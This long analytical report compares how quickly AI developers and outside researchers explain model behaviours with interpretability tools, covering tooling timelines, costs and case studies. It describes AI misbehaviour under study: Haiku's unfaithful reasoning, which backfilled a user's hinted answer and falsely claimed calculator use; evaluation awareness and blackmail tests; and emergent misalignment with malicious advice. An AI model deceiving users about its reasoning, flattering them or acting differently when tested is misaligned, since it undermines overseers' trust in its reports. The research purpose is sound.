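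Language models often write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before giving an answer. The reasoning is unfaithful if the written steps aren't the ones that produced the answer. Researchers had already shown that this happens, for example by making a change to a prompt that altered the answer but that the written reasoning didn't mention. Lindsey and colleagues wanted to see how faithful and unfaithful reasoning differ inside the model.

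In one of the three cases the researchers compared, Haiku had to find the square root of 0.64, and the graph showed that it did so by computing the square root of 64. In another, it had to find the cosine of 23,423, which it cannot compute without a tool. It wrote that it had used a calculator, which it did not have, and the graph contained no sign of a real calculation. The researchers concluded that it was probably guessing, though the graph is incomplete and could have missed a calculation.

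The third case used the same cosine, but the user claimed to have worked out the final answer by hand and got 4. To reach the final answer, Haiku had to multiply the cosine by 5. An honest calculation would run

$$\cos(23423) \;\rightarrow\; \times\, 5 \;\rightarrow\; \text{answer}$$

Haiku wrote its steps in this order and gave 0.8 as the cosine. In the graph, however, the 0.8 came from the user's hint:

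$$4 \;\rightarrow\; \div\, 5 \;\rightarrow\; 0.8$$

Features for the hinted "4" and for the "5" fed into features for dividing by 5, which led the model to output "8" after the decimal point. The model had worked backward from the hinted answer to get the intermediate step, then presented that step as if it led to the answer.

Readers could not have detected this from the output alone. The cosine of 23,423 radians is about 0.755, which rounds to 0.8, so a reader who checked the step could easily have believed that Haiku had calculated it.

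The researchers tested the graph by suppressing each group of features in turn. Every suppression weakened the features later in the chain, and suppressing the "4", the "5" or the division moved the model's response away from 0.8. They also tested it by changing the hint. In the cosine problem, Haiku's reasoning consistently ended at whatever answer the user had suggested. In the square-root problem, Haiku sometimes second-guessed itself but always reached the correct result.

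Of these steps, only the graph and the suppression required access to the weights. Any user could have changed the hint and seen the answer change with it. If the intermediate value had moved from 0.8 to 0.6 when the hint changed from 4 to 3, the user could also have guessed that the model was dividing by 5. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that they had a clear idea of what they would find, so access to the model's internals did more to confirm this explanation than to suggest it.

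To make the same comparison, an outsider would have needed an open-weight model that could solve the easy problem honestly and write plausible working for the hard one. The first demonstrations of Anthropic's free tracing library used models with one and two billion parameters, and models that small often fail at calculations with several steps. A larger open-weight model might manage, but the outsider would then need a feature dictionary for it. Anthropic's staff probably benefited more here from having a capable model with a dictionary already trained than from having the weights as such.

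The explanation is also incomplete, because the graph does not show why Haiku used the hint. The researchers suggest that features for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, may be responsible, but they did not find the link. The lag is uncertain too, because it depends on the starting point. It runs from the earlier reports of unfaithful reasoning to March 2025, or is zero if measured from this particular backwards calculation.

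### Internal features in system cards

By late 2025, Anthropic was using features to examine models before release and describing the results in system cards, the documents that developers publish about a new model's abilities and safety tests. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, from the end of September 2025, has a 26-page section on these investigations, according to *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card and alignment*, an online discussion of the document.

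It mainly investigates evaluation awareness, the model's ability to recognise when it is being tested. This matters because a model might behave well only when it detects a test. Fortune (2025) reported that Sonnet 4.5 was far better at recognising its situation than earlier Claude models. According to the summary of the findings in *Tim Hua's Shortform*, evaluation awareness increased during post-training, the stage that turns a pretrained model into an assistant, and features related to evaluations became active more often.

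Anthropic's researchers then suppressed these features. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* describes one set of tests, in which emails tempted the model to blackmail someone. With the features suppressed, the model mentioned much less often that it might be in a test. In some cases it also misbehaved more, though it still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models.

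The experiment gives causal evidence that these features influence behaviour, and Anthropic had that evidence by the time it released the model. But the experiment explains less than the Haiku graphs do, because steering a feature shows that it affects behaviour, but not what activates it or how it changes the output.

Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes the use of features during training. *White-Box Interpretability*, a third-party summary of the card, says researchers trained an SAE on a snapshot of the model taken during post-training. The SAE's features included "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion". Another page of the summary, *Section 4b*, describes an automated system that regularly sampled transcripts from training and used features to look for deception, distress, evaluation awareness and reward hacking (earning a high score without doing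 the task as intended).

Finding a deception feature in a transcript can reveal a possible problem but does not yet explain it. To find the features that affected the output, the researchers used gradient attribution, which quickly estimates the effect of switching a feature off. In the examples from Claude 3 Sonnet, the estimates had a correlation of 0.8 with the effect of actually switching features off, so they are a good guide but not a substitute for the experiment.

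Neither card shows how long the work took, because a release date and the length of a section do not reveal when a team started. Outsiders also had limited means of checking the results. Fortune's report on Sonnet 4.5 mentions outside evaluators alongside Anthropic's own, but behavioural tests do not check which features caused the behaviour. Outsiders would need the SAE and a way to intervene in the model to do that. Commentators such as Hua could discuss the steering results but could not rerun them on Sonnet 4.5.

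### Why the work was fast

The inputs that outsiders lacked differ from study to study.

| Study | Results published | What outsiders lacked | What outsiders could use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Templeton and colleagues on Claude 3 Sonnet | 11 weeks after the model's release | Weights, SAEs, the model's size | The method and examples of features |
| Gao and colleagues on GPT-4 | 15 months after release | Weights, the GPT-4 SAE | Code, SAEs for GPT-2, a website of GPT-4 features |
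| Lindsey and colleagues on Claude 3.5 Haiku | 5 months after release | Weights, CLTs, fine-tuning data, the model with a hidden goal | The method, interactive graphs and the code for displaying them |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card | At release | Weights, SAEs, versions from during training | The published results and the chatbot |
| Claude Mythos Preview system card | With the model's announcement | Weights, the SAE, the training snapshot, training transcripts | The published results |

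Anthropic's results came sooner after each model's release, but the dates do not form a single trend because the type of result changes, from a dictionary to traced mechanisms and then to steering and monitoring. A team can monitor a model with features sooner than it can explain a behaviour step by step. The dates also measure the time since a model's release, not the time since someone reported a behaviour.

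The Haiku study has the best information about working time. According to Lindsey and colleagues, when the method works, a trained researcher can sometimes spot the key mechanism in a graph in under ten minutes, and the overall picture is usually clear within one to two hours. If one graph in four succeeds and unsuccessful graphs take as long as successful ones, a team would need roughly four to eight hours for each readable mechanism, plus validation time, which is very fast for a research project.

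Those hours exclude the time spent training the CLTs, collecting activations from every layer and building the interface for exploring the graphs, which the researchers describe as essential. The paper has 27 authors, who also thank the teams that trained Haiku and maintained the computing cluster. A university group with Haiku's weights but none of this support might have taken far longer.

The authors argue that their method saves time because it suggests explanations that researchers would otherwise have to guess and test one by one. This is plausible, and they say that several of their results surprised them. But they also say they did not record their hypotheses in advance or run a blinded comparison. Nobody timed their work against that of a second team studying the same model without attribution graphs. The study therefore shows that a developer can produce causally tested explanations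 within five months of a model's release, but not how long the same staff would have needed with older tools.

The published case studies of Haiku cannot separate the value of the dictionary from that of the weights, because they all used cross-layer transcoders (CLTs). Ameisen and colleagues expect that simpler transcoders, or even graphs built from the model's own neurons, would still yield interesting results. If they are right, a team with the weights could have made progress without the 30-million-feature CLT.

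## Records of cost and tooling for outside researchers

Outsiders who study open-weight models have the weights, but they may lack a feature dictionary, software that turns it into graphs, or enough computing power to run both. Organisations usually announce such tools on a definite date, and some also publish what the tools cost to make. These records show the earliest date an outsider could have done a piece of work, but not whether anyone did.

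### What outsiders could run, and when

When Anthropic published circuit tracing on 27 March 2025, outsiders could read the method and browse the company's graphs of Claude 3.5 Haiku, but they had no ready-made library for tracing other models. The table counts days from that date. Its dates come from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and *The Residual Stream*, the blog of Neuronpedia, the website that hosts many of these tools. A label such as 2B in a model's name gives the model's size in billions of parameters.

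| Date | Days since the method | What outsiders could newly do |
|---|---|---|
| 29 May 2025 | 63 | Build and test graphs for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B |
| 6 August 2025 | 132 | Use cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) for both models, and build graphs for Qwen3 4B on Neuronpedia |
| 12 November 2025 | 230 | Browse features of Llama 3.3 70B and gpt-oss-20b on Neuronpedia |
| 19 December 2025 | 267 | Download transcoders for every layer of Gemma 3, up to 27B |
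| 28 January 2026 | 307 | Build graphs for Gemma 3 |
| 21 April 2026 | 390 | Include attention in circuit tracing on Neuronpedia |

The 63 days before the library came out are only a rough measure of how far behind outsiders were. A skilled outside team could have written its own version in March or even earlier, because Google's transcoders for Gemma 2 2B already existed and Ameisen and colleagues say the core logic of their graphs is essentially the same as in Dunefsky and colleagues' 2024 work. But the 63 days also don't include the time Anthropic's staff spent using the method before they published it.

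The first tools also covered few models. In *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method* (2025), Johnny Lin, who created Neuronpedia, reported that the site could build a graph from a visitor's own prompt in a few seconds, but only for Gemma 2 2B. Visitors had made almost 5,000 graphs by 13 June, which shows how easy graphs had become to make, but not how many of them explained anything.

In August, the site added Qwen3 4B with a limit of 64 tokens per prompt (Lin, 2025, *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*). That limit leaves ample room for the Dallas prompt but not for the long chain of thought that Qwen3 4B writes before it answers. Visitors also could not steer the model from its graphs until November, when Neuronpedia announced that feature in *Llama 3.3 70B, Temporal Feature Analysis, Featured Research, gpt-oss-20b*. So for about three months, anyone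 could form a hypothesis about Qwen3 4B on the website but needed their own hardware to test it.

Anthropic's free library builds graphs from an existing dictionary but does not train one. Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) note in *CLT-Forge* that companies such as Anthropic have not released their training software. Their own library, from March 2026, covers the whole process from collecting activations to exploring the finished graph. They believe it is the first open-source software to train CLTs on a model with a billion parameters. This seems to conflict with the releases of August 2025, which included CLTs for Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 2 2B and a training library from EleutherAI, a non-profit research group. Outsiders could probably first train a CLT at this scale without writing the software themselves in August 2025.

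### What a dictionary costs to train

Ameisen and colleagues estimate the compute needed to train CLTs for two of Google's open models. For Gemma 2 2B, a CLT with 2 million features and 1 billion training tokens would take $3.8 \times 10^{20}$ floating-point operations (FLOP), or single arithmetic steps. That is roughly 210 hours on one Nvidia H100, a processor widely used to train language models. For Gemma 2 9B, a CLT with 5 million features and 3 billion tokens would take $6.9 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP, or roughly 3,844 hours on one H100. Both times assume that the processor runs at half its peak speed.

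A short calculation comes close to both estimates and can be extended to other models. Let $F$ be the number of features, $T$ the number of training tokens, $L$ the number of layers in the model and $d$ its width, the number of values it keeps for each token at each layer. Every feature has one encoder vector of length $d$. Because it writes to its own layer and all later ones, it also has between one and $L$ decoder vectors of the same length, or about $L/2$ on average. The CLT therefore has about $F d\,(1 + L/2)$ weights.

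As a rule of thumb, training takes six operations per weight per token: two to compute the output and four to work out how to adjust the weights. The total compute $C$ is then

$$C \approx 6\, T F d \left(1 + \frac{L}{2}\right)$$

For Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers and a width of 2,304, the formula gives $3.9 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP. For Gemma 2 9B, which has 42 layers and a width of 3,584, it gives $7.1 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP. Both results are within 3% of the published estimates.

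The same formula can illustrate what a much larger open model would require, such as Llama 3.3 70B, which has 80 layers and a width of 8,192. The last row of the table uses the number of features and tokens from Anthropic's largest CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku. It does not estimate what Anthropic spent, because the company has not published Haiku's size. The price of $3 per H100-hour is a simplifying assumption, since rental rates vary between providers and over time.

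| Model | Features | Tokens | H100-hours | Time on eight H100s | Cost at an assumed $3 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 2 million | 1 billion | 210 | 26 hours | $630 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 5 million | 3 billion | 3,844 | 20 days | $11,500 |
| An open 70B model | 5 million | 3 billion | 17,000 | 3 months | $51,000 |
| An open 70B model | 30 million | 16 billion | 540,000 | nearly 8 years | $1.6 million |

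A university group could pay for the first row with a small grant, and for the second with some planning. The last row would need a large cluster and a budget that few academic groups have. Most of the increase between the second row and the last comes from the dictionary. Moving from 9 to 70 billion parameters multiplies the cost by a little over four, while the extra features and tokens multiply it by 32. An outside team could therefore afford a modest dictionary for a large model. It is harder to say how much that dictionary would miss, because Gao and colleagues found that larger models need larger dictionaries.

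These totals also include many multiplications by zero, because only a few hundred of a CLT's features are typically active on any one token and ordinary software processes them all. Software that skips the inactive features (a sparse kernel) could in principle reduce the compute by a factor of up to $L/2$, according to Ameisen and colleagues. For an 80-layer model, that is a factor of up to 40, which would reduce the 540,000 H100-hours to about 13,500 and the 17,000 to about 400. The researchers had not tried this. They expected communication between processors to become the bottleneck, and they noted that their training method also sends corrections to inactive features and that a sparse kernel would drop those corrections.

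Draye and colleagues have since built part of this saving into CLT-Forge. For each token, their software looks up only the decoder vectors of the active features and adds them. This was faster than the ordinary calculation only when fewer than about 20 features were active for a dictionary 8 times as wide as the model, or fewer than about 100 for one 32 times as wide. Fewer features are active as training progresses, so the software starts with the ordinary method and switches during training.

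They also report a real run, in which they trained a CLT for Llama 3.2 1B on 300 million tokens, with 65,536 features in each of 16 layers, or about 1 million in total. It took 17 hours on eight H100s, which is 136 H100-hours and would cost about $400 at the assumed price. This is about seven times the 19 H100-hours that the formula gives. The processors may have run well below half their peak speed or spent much of the time waiting for data, or the software may have processed the tokens more than once. If a team training a CLT for Gemma 2 2B had the same overhead, its 210 hours would become nearly 1,500. A company with engineers who specialise in large training runs can probably keep this overhead lower, but that advantage doesn't depend on owning the model.

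The formula also leaves out storage. A CLT learns from the activations of every layer at once, and reading them from disk is usually faster than running the model again each time. For the Llama 3.2 1B run, the activations took up about 20 terabytes. Draye and colleagues reduced this to about 4 terabytes by rounding the numbers more coarsely and compressing the files, which introduced a 12.5% error in the stored values. Scaling the uncompressed figure up to 80 layers, a width of 8,192 and 16 billion tokens gives about 21,000 terabytes. A university department is unlikely to have room for that, even after compression.

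Simpler transcoders avoid some of these problems. A per-layer transcoder has one decoder vector for each feature, instead of the average of $L/2$ in a CLT for a model with $L$ layers, so for the 70B model with 5 million features the 17,000 H100-hours would fall to about 800. It also needs much less network bandwidth between processors. Ameisen and colleagues say that training a CLT uses $L$ times as much per processor. But per-layer transcoders need more features to perform as well as CLTs. When the researchers compared the two types with equal compute, CLTs did better on some measures and about the same on others. The advantage of per-layer transcoders for a small team is that it can train them one layer at a time on modest hardware.

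### What a dictionary costs to use

Tracing with an existing dictionary takes little compute. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, looked for planning in five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, using transcoders that Hanna and others had already published. They report that the experiments take about one day on a single H200, an Nvidia processor with about 140 gigabytes of memory, and run more slowly on a processor with 40 gigabytes. They recommend 3 terabytes of disk space because the models, transcoders and graphs are large.

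The Qwen3 study's one day of computing is 24 processor-hours, while training the cross-layer transcoder (CLT) for Gemma 2 9B would take 3,844. The figures are not strictly comparable because the Qwen3 study used per-layer transcoders and a faster processor, but a 160-fold difference is too large for that to matter much. A more serious limitation is that the one-day figure covers only running the finished experiments, not failed attempts or the hours people spent reading graphs and labelling features.

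Outside researchers can do smaller projects at no cost. The main tutorial for Anthropic's free library, *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025), runs on the free GPUs in Google's Colab service, according to the library's documentation. These GPUs have 15 gigabytes of memory, which is enough for Gemma 2 2B.

Neuronpedia also reduces the human work. It publishes feature labels that language models write after reading the texts that activate each feature. Its November 2025 update describes a tool by Giuseppe Birardi that automatically groups the features in a graph by checking how they respond to a set of test prompts. Birardi tried it on questions about US state capitals, where the right groups are fairly obvious. The tool may do less well on behaviours that nobody has explained yet.

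Using a dictionary costs much less than training one, so a single published dictionary can save every later team most of the expense, but it cannot serve every project. For *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), a study of how Gemma 3 4B handles images and text, researchers trained their own transcoders on a dataset they had put together. Google had published transcoders for the same model only two months earlier, probably too late for them to use.

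### Which open models have dictionaries

Llama 3.3 70B is the largest open model with a well-documented public dictionary. The interpretability company Goodfire trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) for it, which Balsam, McGrath and colleagues (2025) released in *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B* on 10 January 2025, eleven weeks before Anthropic published circuit tracing. The SAE that Neuronpedia hosts covers only layer 50 of the model's 80 layers, so researchers can use it to find features and steer with them, but not to trace how features in one layer activate features in the next.

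| Open-weight model | Developer | Public dictionary | Enough for an attribution graph? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | Meta | SAE for one layer | No |
| Gemma 3, up to 27B | Google | SAEs and transcoders for every layer | Yes |
| gpt-oss-20b | OpenAI | SAEs and a CLT | Yes |
| Qwen3, up to 14B | Alibaba | Transcoders | Yes |

The largest model in this table for tracing circuits therefore has 27 billion parameters, not 70 billion. Neuronpedia also lists SAEs for more recent models, including Qwen 3.5, Gemma 4 and Olmo 3, as well as Alibaba's own Qwen Scope collection. The site's 2026 catalogue includes DeepSeek-V4-Flash but no SAE or transcoder under that name. Neuronpedia also offers ready-made versions of the Jacobian lens, another method for reading a model's internal states. In July 2026 these covered 36 models, and the largest was again a 70B Llama.

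The Gemma 3 dictionaries are part of Gemma Scope 2, which Google DeepMind (2025) believes is the largest open release of interpretability tools by any AI company. To make it, Google DeepMind stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained over a trillion parameters in total, roughly 37 times as many as in the largest model it covers. No outside group has published anything close to this scale. According to Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, every SAE trained on a base model also has a version adapted to the chat model. Outsiders studying Gemma 3 can therefore look for features related to refusal, which Haiku's pretraining-only dictionaries mostly missed, without Google's fine-tuning data.

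According to the collection's download page, *Gemma Scope 2*, Google trained cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest models, which have 270 million and 1 billion parameters. For the larger models, researchers have to build their graphs from per-layer transcoders. The *Gemma Scope 2 Technical Paper* suggests that cross-layer methods could help explain jailbreaks and unfaithful chains of thought, both of which Anthropic traced in Haiku. But the two smallest models are probably too weak to be useful for studying unfaithful reasoning.

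Hanna and Ameisen see the shortage of dictionaries, specifically open transcoders for large models, as the main obstacle to larger studies. They describe their own work as the largest study of feature circuits on open models so far, and say that work on models above 8 billion parameters is still rare. Gemma Scope 2 has eased the shortage by raising the upper limit on model size from 14 to 27 billion parameters. Hanna and Ameisen also say that Qwen3 models of up to 14 billion parameters struggle with the tasks needed to study behaviours such as unfaithful reasoning. Even a perfect dictionary would not have solved this problem, because a model has to show a behaviour before researchers can explain it.

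Outside researchers also depend more on the decisions of whoever hosts their tools. Goodfire originally offered its Llama SAE through an interactive map and a paid API, which lets other programs send requests to the model. According to a February 2026 note on Goodfire's *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B*, the company no longer supports either. Researchers could keep using the SAE because it was public and Neuronpedia had added it three months earlier.

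### Running models that are too large for one laboratory

Weights are of little use to a team that cannot run them. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, which take up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes each. A team would need at least eleven 80-gigabyte H100s just to load it.

In *NNsight and NDIF* (2024), Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues surveyed 184 interpretability papers and recorded how well the largest model in each scored on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Of the papers published since February 2023, 60.6% used only models that scored below 40%, where guessing would score 25%, although much better open-weight models were available by then. The researchers suspect this was partly because large models are difficult to run. Cost may not be the only reason, since many researchers choose small models because they are easier to understand. The survey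 predates the tracing tools of 2025.

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues address the cost of running large models by letting researchers share them. A researcher uses a free library called NNsight to specify which internal values to read or change. NNsight turns these instructions into a file and sends it to the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a service that keeps large models running. NDIF carries out the instructions while the model processes the prompt, then sends back only the requested values. Several people can use the same copy of the model at once, so nobody has to pay for a whole cluster. Their example of a model large enough to need this is Llama 3.1 405B.

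A service like this gives researchers white-box access but not a dictionary of features. With NNsight alone, they can steer a very large model or test which of its layers matter for an answer, but they can't build a graph of features. In January 2026 Neuronpedia announced that *circuit-tracer* could use NNsight to run many more types of model, including Gemma 3. According to *circuit-tracer*'s documentation, this option is still experimental, slower and less memory-efficient. Users also still have to find or train transcoders for their model.

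A well-funded company can work with even larger open models on its own. Goodfire says its engineers applied core interpretability techniques to Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters, in one overnight run. They modified software for serving the model to users so that it also saved activations. Goodfire did not develop Kimi K2, so its engineers had no special access to the model. But their resources were much closer to a developer's than to a typical university group's, which suggests that money and engineering can make up for much of the lack of special access once the weights are public.

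### Tracing circuits without a dictionary

These costs would matter less if researchers could trace circuits in the model's own neurons. Most neurons respond to several unrelated things, but in November 2025 the research organisation Transluce published evidence that this is less of an obstacle than people had assumed. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues report that MLP neurons are "as sparse a feature basis as SAEs", which roughly means that a circuit made of neurons need not be larger than one made of SAE features. They used this finding to build a system that traces circuits directly in neurons.

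This is good evidence against the view that missing transcoders are the bottleneck, and Hanna and Ameisen themselves mention neurons as a possible way around the problem. A team using neurons can start work on the day a company releases a model's weights, without first spending thousands of H100-hours training transcoders. The method would also work for any open model the team can run, so researchers could compare model families that have no transcoders.

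A small circuit can still be hard to read. If an important neuron responds to legal documents, the colour green and the letter Q, someone has to work out which of these matters on a given prompt. Ameisen and colleagues found that neurons become easier to interpret the more strongly they are active, so the problem may be smaller for the neurons that contribute most to an answer. Neuronpedia has also added pages for 8.6 million neurons in nine models, which should save some of the labelling work.

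The better neurons work, the less credit Anthropic's dictionary deserves for the Haiku study. A direct test would give two similar teams the same open-weight model and the same behaviour to study, give only one of them a dictionary, and compare how long they took.

### Who built the open tools

The term "outside researcher" suggests someone working without a developer's help, but most of the open tools exist because developers did help.

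| Contributor | Position | What it supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic staff | Developer | The method, mentoring and advice |
| Anthropic Fellows | Mixed team | *circuit-tracer*, transcoders for Qwen3, CLTs for Gemma 2 2B |
| Google DeepMind | Developer | Gemma Scope and Gemma Scope 2 |
| Decode Research | Independent organisation | Neuronpedia |
| EleutherAI | Non-profit developer of small open models | A library for training CLTs |
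| Goodfire | Interpretability company | SAEs for Llama models |

The Anthropic Fellows Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski wrote the tracing library. Anthropic says they were mentored by Emmanuel Ameisen and Jack Lindsey, who were the lead authors on its two circuit-tracing papers. Lin writes that Anthropic also spent significant time helping other organisations understand the method and implement it properly. By August 2025, researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire, EleutherAI and Decode Research had written a joint overview of the field. For one part of it, four teams shared the work of building and comparing eleven types of transcoder, and Lin thinks a single team would have taken longer. Anthropic also helps fund Neuronpedia, along with several charities.

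Release dates do not show how quickly outsiders would have caught up on their own. The library came out after 63 days partly because its authors could consult the method's inventors. If Anthropic had published only the paper, outsiders might have needed many more months. Comparing the speed of developers and outsiders therefore measures the developers' advantage when they share their methods and staff time, and would underestimate it in a field where they shared nothing.

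Mixed teams can also help separate the effect of expertise from that of privileged access. Hanna was based at the University of Amsterdam when he studied Qwen3 as an Anthropic Fellow, with grants from OpenAI and Google, and his co-author Ameisen works at Anthropic. None of these three companies makes Qwen3, which is Alibaba's model. The two researchers knew the method as well as anyone but had only public access to the model. If such teams explain behaviours in open models about as quickly as Anthropic's staff do in Claude, expertise and tools probably matter more than owning the model.

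CLT-Forge is closer to independent work. Its developers are mainly from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Tübingen and the University of Toronto, and they credit public bodies and charities with most of their funding. However, they followed Anthropic's published advice on training and used *circuit-tracer* to build their graphs. Their library appeared about a year after the method, but that delay is a poor measure of how long outsiders need when working alone, because the developers had less reason to hurry once other tools were available.

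## Behaviours explained by both developers and outside researchers

Release dates and prices show when outsiders could start work on a behaviour, but not how long they then needed to explain it. Behaviours that a developer and outside researchers both explained, each using the models they had access to, are better evidence. These cases resemble natural experiments because the behaviour is the same but the access differs. The models and researchers also differ, so the time between the two explanations reflects all of the developer's advantages, not just access to the weights.

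Emergent misalignment is the best-documented case. In February 2025, Jan Betley and other outside researchers reported that fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with insecure code, led it to give malicious answers in conversations unrelated to code. It sometimes answered open-ended questions with fantasies of world domination, or named Hitler as its ideal dinner guest.

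Betley's group did not have GPT-4o's weights. They discovered the behaviour by fine-tuning the model through OpenAI's paid service, which did not let them look inside the model for the cause. The case also avoids one of the biases in measuring lags, because OpenAI did not choose the date of the first report.

### How OpenAI traced the behaviour to personas

Four months later, in June 2025, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI published an explanation in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They first checked how general the behaviour was. Besides testing insecure code, they had GPT-4o write 6,000 requests in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, along with correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers. Fine-tuning on wrong answers in any field made the model broadly misaligned, but fine-tuning on correct answers did not. For example, after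 training on bad car maintenance advice, the model suggested a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme when asked for quick ways to make money.

To look for the cause, the researchers trained an SAE with 2.1 million features (which they call latents) on activations from the middle layer of GPT-4o's base model, the version produced by pretraining. They used 136 billion tokens of the model's pretraining data because they suspected that the concepts behind the behaviour form during pretraining.

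They then applied the SAE to the chat version of GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning, using 44 prompts from Betley's group that tend to bring out the behaviour. For each feature $i$ they calculated the change in its average activation:

$$\Delta_i = \bar{a}_i^{\text{after}} - \bar{a}_i^{\text{before}}$$

This kind of comparison is called model diffing. The researchers averaged the changes over nine misaligned models and kept the 1,000 features with notable increases, or about one in 2,000.

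A feature can become more active without affecting the answers, so they tested all 1,000 by steering. They added a multiple of the feature's direction $d_i$ to the activations $h$ at every token:

$$h' = h + \alpha\, d_i$$

For the most promising features, the researchers adjusted the steering strength $\alpha$ so that at most 10% of answers became incoherent. Ten features stood out for how misaligned they could make the original GPT-4o. Steering in the opposite direction made the fine-tuned models less misaligned.

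Wang and colleagues named the feature with the largest effect "toxic persona". In web text, it responds most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters, and in chats, to jailbreaks that ask the model to play a role. Several of the other nine features concern sarcasm, such as satirical bad advice. The toxic persona feature had only the tenth-largest increase in activation, and none of the other nine was in the top 30. Reading only the features that had increased most would have missed nearly all of them, so finding them depended largely on steering.

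Wang and colleagues propose that the model learns many kinds of character from its pretraining text, including malicious ones. Fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the malicious characters because they make bad advice more likely. These characters also have other behaviours, which then appear in unrelated conversations.

This account has good evidence beyond the steering. In the main comparison, the toxic persona feature increased more in every misaligned model than in any aligned one. It also increased when only 5% of the training answers were wrong, even though the models still scored 0% for misalignment on the behavioural test.

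The account is less detailed than the attribution graphs of Claude 3.5 Haiku. It identifies features that control the behaviour but doesn't trace how they lead to a particular answer, which Wang and colleagues say may require work on circuits.

### What OpenAI had besides the weights

GPT-4o's weights alone would not have been enough to repeat the whole study, which also used a "helpful-only" version of the model that OpenAI had never trained to refuse harmful requests. Wang and colleagues used this version to test whether emergent misalignment depends on safety training, perhaps because fine-tuning undoes it. After fine-tuning on wrong answers, the helpful-only model became about as misaligned as the ordinary one, so undoing safety training can't be the full explanation.

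They also trained o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, by reinforcement learning, which scores the model's answers instead of giving it answers to imitate. Rewarding wrong answers made this model misaligned too. A score carries much less information than a written answer, and the model could not have copied a malicious style from scores alone, which suggests that it already had some representation of one. In its chain of thought, the retrained model sometimes described itself as having a "bad boy" persona, while the original often referred to its role as ChatGPT.

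Developers' private pretraining data may have mattered less. Arditi and Chen (2025), in *Finding "misaligned persona" features in open-weight models*, trained SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on a mix of public web text and public chat logs, with a small amount of misaligned text. When they varied the mix for Llama, SAEs trained on pretraining text revealed substantially fewer features related to misalignment than SAEs trained on chats. Public chat logs therefore seem at least as useful for this purpose as a company's private pretraining data. However, they made this comparison at one layer of one small model and called it an initial analysis.

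OpenAI's SAE was also much larger. It had 16 times as many features as each of Arditi and Chen's and used about 270 times as many training tokens. An SAE has one encoder vector and one decoder vector per feature, so the rule of thumb of six operations per weight per token gives

$$C \approx 12\, T F d$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens, $F$ the number of features and $d$ the width of the model. For one of the Llama SAEs, with 131,072 features, 500 million tokens and a width of 4,096, this is $3.2 \times 10^{18}$ operations. An H100 running at half its peak speed would finish in under two hours, not counting the time to run Llama itself. OpenAI has not published GPT-4o's width. If it were the same as Llama's, the larger SAE would take about 7,800 H100-hours, or $23,000 at the price of $3 an hour assumed earlier. GPT-4o is probably wider, although software that skips inactive features would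 reduce the cost.

That sum is large for most university groups, though small for OpenAI. But the outside researchers did not need an SAE that large, because they were studying smaller models.

### The same behaviour in open-weight models

Wang and colleagues describe three concurrent studies that support their findings. Turner and colleagues looked for the simplest setting in which emergent misalignment occurs. They produced it in models as small as 0.5 billion parameters, and a model with 14 billion gave misaligned answers 40% of the time while remaining 99% coherent. Chua and colleagues found the behaviour in reasoning models, where the chain of thought sometimes revealed it.

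To find the mechanism, Soligo and colleagues averaged a model's activations separately over its aligned and misaligned answers, and took the difference as a direction. Adding that direction to an aligned model made it misaligned, and removing it from many different misaligned models made them more aligned. This causal test is much like OpenAI's but required no SAE. However, the direction has no label, and it lacks the texts that come with each SAE feature and help to show what the feature represents.

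Arditi and Chen did their work in May 2025, before OpenAI published. They count as a mixed team because they worked in the Anthropic Fellows programme and were mentored by Jack Lindsey of Anthropic. They fine-tuned Llama and Qwen on the bad medical advice that Turner and colleagues had compiled. In each model they examined the 200 features that best matched the resulting change in activations, then used steering to test which ones made misaligned answers to multiple-choice questions more likely.

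The features resembled OpenAI's. One feature in Llama responds to jailbreaks that ask for an evil character, and steering the model with it produced plans for destruction. Other features concern psychological manipulation, and some in Qwen concern sarcasm and fictional villains. Switching off ten such features in one layer significantly reduced the share of misaligned answers, though not to zero.

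The same features also became more active in the harmless comparison model, which was fine-tuned on *good* medical advice, but the increase was smaller. Arditi and Chen found this surprising and did not explain it. The result suggests that part of the increase comes from fine-tuning in general, so a before-and-after comparison alone may exaggerate the role of bad advice.

They stopped the project when they learned of OpenAI's similar work, and later released their first results and their SAEs. Neuronpedia was hosting the SAEs by 12 September 2025.

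### Later work outside OpenAI

By February 2026, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University were using the mechanism to prevent the behaviour. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, used an SAE that Goodfire had already trained for Llama 3.1 8B and adapted OpenAI's procedure to find 20 features that control misalignment. They then fine-tuned the model on bad financial advice while penalising any change in those features towards misalignment. For a feature that rises with misalignment, the training objective is roughly

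$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda \max\left(0,\; z - z_{\text{base}}\right)^2$$

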